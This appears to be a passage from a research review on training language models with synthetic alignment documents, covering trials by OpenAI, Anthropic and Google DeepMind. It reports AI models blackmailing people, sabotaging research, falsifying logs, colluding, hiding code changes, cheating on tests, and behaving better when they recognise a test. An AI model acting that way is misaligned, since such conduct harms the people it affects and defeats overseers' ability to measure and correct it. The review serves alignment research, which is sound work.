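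The fictional settings limit interference from a model's existing associations, but they also remove support that a real value might get from the rest of the training data. That data contains a great deal about honesty and cruelty, but almost none of it depends on the order of tie-breaks in a shipping charter. Honesty might therefore be harder to overwrite, although ordinary text also contains many reasons to be dishonest.

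Post-training was also limited, as the instruction stage used about a tenth of the tokens in Olmo 3's full post-training and included no preference training. More training could reinforce the documents' values or erode them further. Baines and colleagues copied public methods and expect that leading developers have better ones, so the results are a reason for concern about published recipes but don't measure how commercial ones perform.

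*Constitutional midtraining* (Cho, Tice and colleagues, 2026) points to the same weakness in a less artificial setting. Cho and colleagues trained 120-billion-parameter models on 394 million tokens of documents based on Anthropic's constitution. These models generalised better than a control and blackmailed people less often, but their advantage did not persist in tests involving pressure or conflict.

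### Could the documents backfire?

So far, the worst outcome has been that the documents stop working. In *Alignment pretraining could backfire* (2026), Alexandre Variengien raises the possibility that they work on moderately capable models but make more capable ones hostile. He labels the argument speculative, and he has no experiment that shows the effect. The argument has five steps:

1. Language models write the documents, and nothing else in the training data refers to the events and articles they invent.
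2. Language models are good at inferring where a text came from, so a capable model should be able to recognise the documents as fabricated.
3. Models learn differently from documents that seem reliable and documents that don't.
4. As post-training gives the model a personality, that personality has to fit what the model has learned, including signs that its developers altered its picture of the world because they didn't trust it.
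5. Fiction offers a ready-made character for this situation, the child who discovers that its parents lied and rebels against them. A model that identifies with this character might deceive its developers.

Variengien cites evidence on the third step. In his account, Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed that base models can implicitly learn a document's quality and change how they use its information. A commenter whom Variengien addresses as one of the alignment pretraining researchers replied that this was out of date, citing Slocum and colleagues (2025). They reportedly found that how reliable a document's source was made little or no difference to training on synthetic documents.

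Variengien pointed out that, according to the same paper, implanted beliefs that contradict basic facts about the world are brittle and internally distinct from genuine knowledge. He suspects that larger models might represent alignment documents this way too.

He also argued that these experiments were too small to settle the matter. He estimated that they used about 20 million and 2 million tokens, compared with 11 billion for alignment pretraining. The 11 billion figure is about twice what Tice and colleagues gave any one model, but even half of it is more than 200 times the number of tokens in the larger experiment.

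#### The replies

The commenter objected mainly to the idea of resentment. Ordinary post-training also shapes a model's character, and more directly. A model that starts with good values might be less likely to resent its training than one that starts neutral and then has values imposed on it.

Another commenter doubted that a model would single out the alignment documents. It would have to understand its situation while training on them, or remember them in detail later. By then it would have trained on many other kinds of synthetic text, and would have no obvious reason to treat these documents differently. The commenter added that there is no natural training set to compare them with, because developers always choose data according to quality, cost and availability.

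Variengien replied that a base model has no single personality while it reads, but that the later assistant may draw on what the base model learned about which documents were real. He also expects models to treat practice problems differently from documents that appear to describe the world, because only those documents interfere with their beliefs.

That distinction is reasonable, but it applies to some alignment documents more than others. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's memos included made-up statistics. For the shipping documents, Baines and colleagues told the generating models to write as humans for human readers and never to mention AI authorship. A model could reasonably regard such texts as deceptive. An openly labelled story or an honest explanation of a model spec doesn't make the same kind of false claim.

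The last step of the argument is the weakest, because recognising a text as invented does not imply resenting whoever supplied it. Human writing also includes many children who learn that their parents made up Father Christmas and don't rebel. Variengien gives a reason why the rebellious character would fit the model's situation, but not why it would fit better than a forgiving one.

Both sides support telling the model that the documents are synthetic and explaining their purpose. The commenter doubts that this disclosure would make the documents less effective, but cites no test. Variengien prefers honest datasets, and gives Claude's constitution as an example of guidance that offers principles without trying to change beliefs about the world. Another option raised in the discussion is to upweight real writing that might encourage cooperation, though there may not be enough of it.

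#### What an experiment would need

A direct test would train three matched models on the same amount of text about well-behaved AIs. One would be trained on synthetic documents presented as real, another on the same documents labeled as synthetic, and the third on genuine articles and stories. A fourth, trained on synthetic documents about an unrelated subject, would show the effect of synthetic text in general. All four would then get the same post-training.

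Researchers would first need to check whether each model could tell the synthetic documents from real ones. They could then show each model how it had been trained and see whether it became more likely to deceive or sabotage its developers. If the argument is right, the model trained on unlabelled documents should behave worse than the one trained on labelled ones, and the gap should be larger in models that are better at spotting fabrications.

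The experiment would have to cover several model sizes, because the prediction is about models more capable than those the documents seem to work on. A negative result from one small model would be weak evidence. If larger models became much better at recognising synthetic documents without becoming more hostile, that would count heavily against the argument. The tests should also give models real opportunities to act, because the contaminated shipping model endorsed the Charter in conversation but then usually chose the cheapest crew.

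## Trials on laboratories' own models

Three commercial developers have run trials on models close to the ones they sell and published the results. OpenAI found that alignment documents had little effect outside situations like those they described. Anthropic reports large gains that lasted through reinforcement learning, and Google DeepMind had mostly positive results after a long run of failures. All three trained on the documents in an extra stage, not in an annealing blend.

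### OpenAI: an effect that fades with distance

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, compares three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. Researchers trained one version on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AIs behave well, and another on the same number of documents in which AIs behave badly. The third skipped this stage. The documents came from the set that Tice and colleagues had released, and the researchers mixed in no replay data.

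All three versions then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training because it might have hidden or amplified the documents' effect. The finished models did about equally well on graduate-level science questions and programming problems, so a stage of only alignment documents did no lasting damage detectable on these tests.

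On the multiple-choice scenarios from *Alignment Pretraining*, the model trained on aligned documents scored best and the one trained on misaligned documents scored worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and all three models scored much higher, perhaps because they reasoned before answering. The gap was also smaller on the textbook scenarios, which had no matching documents.

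The order did not hold in seven tests that used chat prompts. These included tests of compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec, deception in conversations taken from real ChatGPT use, blackmail, and the removal of safety checks. The two document-trained models scored about the same on five tests. The model trained on aligned documents did better on the blackmail test, while the one trained on misaligned documents did better on a benchmark about long-term human well-being. Both did at least as well as the untreated model on every chat test, and clearly better on those two.

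The agentic tests looked for covert rule-breaking and for cheating on coding tasks that had no honest solution. The model trained on the aligned documents scored best on tests of falsified logs and collusion between agents, but worst on a test that involved checking long documents. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

#### Does any document about misalignment help?

OpenAI's researchers have no firm explanation for why misaligned documents help. They suggest that both sets of documents make alignment failures more salient to the model, so it needs fewer examples to learn good behaviour during reinforcement learning. They compare this with earlier findings that undesirable data can be useful if the context marks it as undesirable.

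The documents make this plausible. One of the misaligned examples is a news feature about an AI monitor that keeps quiet about a security flaw. The article presents the silence as a problem for researchers to solve, so a model could learn from it that such conduct is wrong.

But the reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers to technical problems and did not directly reward honesty or restraint. Scores still rose during this training on every chat test except blackmail, so the models may just have become better at thinking through what a prompt requires. The salience hypothesis would have to explain why the documents made that process more effective.

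A fourth run, on 340 million tokens about an unrelated subject, could test part of this. If it produced the same gains, the subject of AI safety would not be the cause. Neutral documents about AI would provide a second control, because they would make AI more salient without describing good or bad conduct.

The researchers say their result might not apply more widely, for several reasons. The dose might be too small, inserting the documents earlier might work better, and other kinds of document, such as explanations of a model spec or demonstrations of reasoning about it, might generalise further. They also warn that documents about misalignment could teach a model to recognise safety tests, or make its reasoning harder to monitor.

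### Anthropic: documents about Claude and stories about AIs

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop Claude from blackmailing people in email-agent tests like the one Li and colleagues used. Nearly all the alignment data for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools. The researchers think Claude therefore treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in such stories.

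Two observations support this. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if its safety training applied mainly to a character named Claude. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that a reduced version of the usual alignment training lowered a smaller model's misalignment rate only slightly before the rate leveled off.

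The researchers tried to change these expectations with two kinds of text. The first kind discusses Claude's constitution, which Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) presents as a detailed account of the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have. To produce these documents, Claude listed about a hundred document types, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, divided them into several thousand subtypes, and drafted documents for each. Another instance of Claude revised the drafts, and a final scoring step removed those that conflicted with the constitution.

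The instructions to the writing model partly address Variengien's objection to invented evidence. They forbid claims about the outside world beyond what the constitution contains, discourage dates and named authors, and call for some documents that criticise the constitution. But they also call for text that could pass for ordinary web pages, and they allow the model to present a document as an Anthropic blog post.

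The second kind of text is openly fictional. In one experiment, the researchers used about 12,000 stories, averaging some 2,500 tokens, in which an AI sets boundaries, handles self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations. The stories describe the character's thoughts as well as its actions and are not about blackmail. Adding them to the constitution documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers are unsure whether the psychological content matters or whether any stories about kind AIs would work as well. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, stories about admirable AIs had much less effect, though that test used multiple-choice questions.

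#### What the documents and the chats achieved

The table gives misalignment rates in per cent. The first two rows are for base models, which also had some ordinary chat training, and the remaining rows are for the finished Claude Sonnet 4.

| Added training | Tokens | Test | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution documents and some stories | Over 300 million | Blackmail | Over 60 | 25 |
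| Constitution documents with more emphasis on stories | – | Blackmail | 65 | 19 |
| Test-like scenarios in which Claude behaves well | 30 million | Three tests | 22 | 15 |
| Test-like scenarios with ethical reasoning | 30 million | Three tests | 22 | 3 |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | Three tests | 22 | 1 |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | Three tests | 22 | About 1 |

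The results for the advice data and the documents are not comparable, although the advice data appear about a hundred times more efficient. Sonnet 4 had already been through Anthropic's full post-training, and its 22% is an average over blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The document experiments measured only blackmail and started with models that behaved much worse.

The chat results show that the explanation in an example matters a lot. Training scenarios almost identical to the test had little effect when Claude merely behaved well in them, but a large effect when it also discussed its values. For the advice data, Claude revised each answer using the relevant part of the constitution. Without that revision, the misalignment rate was 19%.

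Kutasov and colleagues also converted each set of documents into questions and answers and trained separate models on those. The models trained on documents learned the contents of the constitution better and invented fewer claims about it. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. The researchers suggest that a model mostly acquires knowledge from documents and learns how to use it from chats.

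Models that gave better answers to open-ended questions about the constitution also blackmailed people less often, which suggests that they had done more than memorise the text. But the beliefs the models attributed to Claude still differed from those they gave as their own, even in the released Claude Opus 4.5.

Blackmail continued to fall as the corpus grew to 350 million tokens. The smaller corpora had slightly different mixtures, so size was not the only variable, though the researchers expect this to make little difference.

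#### Through reinforcement learning

To test persistence, the researchers prepared four versions of a smaller, Haiku-class model. One had only general chat and agent training. The other three had also been trained on the constitution documents, and two of these had been fine-tuned on harmlessness or on questions about Claude's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning in environments that reward harmless behaviour.

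The models that started out more aligned kept their lead throughout on the blackmail tests, the constitution questions and a broader automated assessment. This is better evidence of persistence than most studies of open models provide, because the experiment uses part of a real production process. But the training also rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents encourage too, so the experiment can't show whether the lead would survive a long period of training that rewards only solved coding problems. Kutasov and colleagues say they would not expect their methods to prevent reward hacking in environments that encourage it.

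### Google DeepMind: useful after many failures

Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team adapted Anthropic's methods and Li and colleagues' model spec mid-training for Gemini 3 Flash. The team began with a "traits document", a short list of qualities it wanted Gemini to show. From this list, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote Reddit threads, emails, research papers and other texts that describe Gemini behaving in those ways. It also wrote chats in which an assistant shows the traits without naming them. The team trained models on these texts, the chats or both, usually starting from a pretrained checkpoint.

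Four tests differed from the single-turn advice in the training chats:

- In a therapy role-play, another model plays a client with delusions and tries to get Gemini to confirm them.
- In tasks with tools, Gemini is under pressure to break a constraint in order to meet a performance target.
- In a version of the email-agent test, Gemini's goals or autonomy are under threat.
- In a five-turn conversation, an auditing model tries to make Gemini violate a particular trait, changing its approach as it goes.

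The chats improved results on all four tests, by amounts the team calls mild to significant. The documents helped on most tests and often added to the benefit of the chats. Human-preference comparisons and agentic coding scores stayed mostly flat, so the final recipe did not obviously damage capability.

The team's early attempts to train on documents went many working weeks without a positive result and often caused severe losses of capability. The first document-trained models could list the desired traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. Documents taught knowledge of the traits much better than chats did, so testing that knowledge alone would have made the early attempts look successful.

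#### Lessons on dose and mixing

Starting from a pretrained checkpoint seemed to help, because training an already fine-tuned model on documents could erase its basic chat skills. This loss also made the safety tests misleading, since a model that could no longer call a tool could appear to be refusing a harmful request. Such a model sometimes made up a reason for not using the tool.

For the chats, the team got better results by blending the new examples with Gemini's ordinary fine-tuning data. Training on the new examples alone at the end was much more likely to make the model behave strangely. The reasoning is the same as for replay, since a set of ethical conversations leaves out most of what users ask for.

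Too many examples of one trait can also teach a model to show it everywhere. In an early attempt, the team wrote chats in which Gemini asked for clarification when a request was vague. Each chat was reasonable on its own, but the trained model then asked for clarification even when asked "What is 1+1?". The team recommends a traits document that explains how to balance the traits and when not to apply them, though it didn't test this separately.

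To find such problems before training, the team had a language model look for recurring patterns in batches of data, merge similar ones, and count how often they appeared. In one common pattern, a character criticises Gemini and then realises that Gemini was right all along. The team discouraged this plot and generic praise of AI, which it suspected would send a confused signal.

The patterns can survive training without affecting a safety score, so a developer who watches only that score could miss them. Removing chats that began with a direct verdict on the user's claim lowered the rate of such openings from 52% to 41%, but the models confirmed delusions about as rarely as before.

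### Alignment documents in released models

Kutasov and colleagues write that Anthropic has applied the techniques in their post to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. These include the documents and stories, the advice data, and reinforcement learning with a wider range of system prompts and tools. OpenAI and Google DeepMind present their trials as research and do not claim to have trained released models on such documents.

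The system cards add little. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 mentions synthetic data in a general list of training sources. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's review of a later card, finds no meaningful change in the training summary.

Anthropic's risk update for Claude Mythos Preview is more informative. It names behaviour learned in pretraining as the root cause of agentic blackmail in Claude models. Anthropic says the remedy took several months to develop and used new data very different from the test. The company did not build close copies of its alignment tests to train on. It redacted parts of the discussion to protect intellectual property, and it does not say how much alignment text it used or when in training it used it. Kutasov and colleagues' prompts to the model that revises the documents say the documents are for pretraining, which suggests they were used early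 but doesn't establish it.

Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people in up to 96% of runs of the original blackmail test, and Anthropic reports that no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards has done so in this test. The documents can't explain all of this improvement, because Haiku 4.5 was one of two released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the test. The other, Sonnet 4.5, also came close to zero on blackmail, but misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. From Opus 4.5 onwards, Anthropic changed several methods at once, and it has not published a version of a released model trained without the documents.

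In a follow-up on agentic misalignment, Anthropic acknowledges the progress on blackmail but describes other failures by agents in simulated workplaces, such as altering records, hiding a code change or mislabeling a transcript. A perfect score on one well-known scenario evidently does not rule out other kinds of misconduct.

### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave better when it realises that it is being tested. If a share $a$ of test prompts gives the test away, and the misalignment rate is $m_T$ on those prompts and $m_R$ on prompts that seem real, the measured rate is

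$$m=a\,m_T+(1-a)\,m_R$$

In an invented example, a model misbehaves in 5% of the tests it recognises as tests and 50% of those it doesn't. If training raises the share it recognises from 20% to 70%, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 41% to 18.5%. This drop would look like a successful treatment, although the model behaves as badly as before in real use.

Alignment documents could plausibly have this effect, because many of those in the OpenAI trial describe AIs in the kinds of situation that safety researchers use as tests. Anthropic chose base models that it had pretrained before publishing the blackmail scenario, so they could not have been trained on descriptions of it. They could still have recognised the dilemma as contrived.

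Recent Claude models seem to notice tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that tests could largely be distinguished from real use by its internal activity. The effects on behaviour have been modest so far. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. None of this shows that the documents are responsible, since more capable models might notice tests anyway.

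Tests built from real conversations are harder for models to recognise as tests. OpenAI's deception test used such conversations, and the model trained on aligned documents did about as well as the one trained on misaligned documents. Google DeepMind screened its audits for realism before running them. Researchers could check the role of test awareness more directly by comparing models trained with and without the documents while suppressing the internal signal that distinguishes tests from real use. If the documents' benefit disappeared, test awareness would be its likely cause.

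### Why the results differ

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Kutasov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Scenarios about fictional AIs | Texts about Gemini's traits | Texts about Claude's constitution, and stories about AIs |
| Amount | 340 million tokens | – | Up to about 350 million tokens |
| Later training | Reasoning, with no safety training | Ordinary chats, often with chats that show the same traits | General chats, then reinforcement learning for harmlessness in the persistence test |
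| Distance of tests from the documents | Near to far | Far | Far for agent tests, near for constitution questions |
| Effect away from the documents | Inconsistent | Positive on most tests | Large |

The amount of text is an unlikely explanation, because OpenAI and Anthropic used similar amounts. The type of document is a better candidate. OpenAI's documents describe characters such as Astra, a monitoring AI in a data centre, and nothing links these characters to the assistant that the model later becomes. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's documents name the model and describe its character. But this link to the model can't be the whole explanation, because only 14 million tokens of stories about fictional AIs significantly reduced misalignment in Anthropic's tests.

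Later training probably matters more. Li and colleagues' documents worked best with fine-tuning examples that agreed with them, and two of the laboratories used something similar. Even the "generic" chats in Anthropic's document experiments came from a production run, so they probably reflected the character the company wanted. The reasoning problems OpenAI used gave the model little to connect with the documents. OpenAI's null result may therefore apply to models given only technical training after the documents, which no developer would release, rather than to models given a full safety programme.

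The results also conflict less than they first appear to. Blackmail was one of the two chat tests on which OpenAI's documents clearly helped, and the aligned ones helped most. Anthropic's headline result is on a version of that test. But OpenAI's misaligned documents helped too, and Anthropic's post includes no comparable control, so some of the fall from 65% to 19% might come from training at length on text about AI conduct of any kind. Anthropic did find that some types of constitution document worked better than others, so the content probably contributes something.

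Effort may also explain part of the difference. OpenAI trained on an existing dataset unchanged, while the other two laboratories revised their documents repeatedly. Google DeepMind's early failures suggest that a first attempt can easily miss an effect that a better corpus would produce. But repeated revision also gives researchers more chances to fit their data to familiar tests, even if they never train on those tests. Anthropic tries to limit this by not using its broader audits while developing a remedy.

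All three laboratories evaluated their own models, and outsiders can't repeat the trials because the base models are private. OpenAI's documents are public and Anthropic has published many of its prompts, so an independent group could at least compare the two kinds of document on an open base model. It would need to train each version of the model further in two ways, with reasoning problems alone and with safety examples added, and include a control trained on unrelated text.
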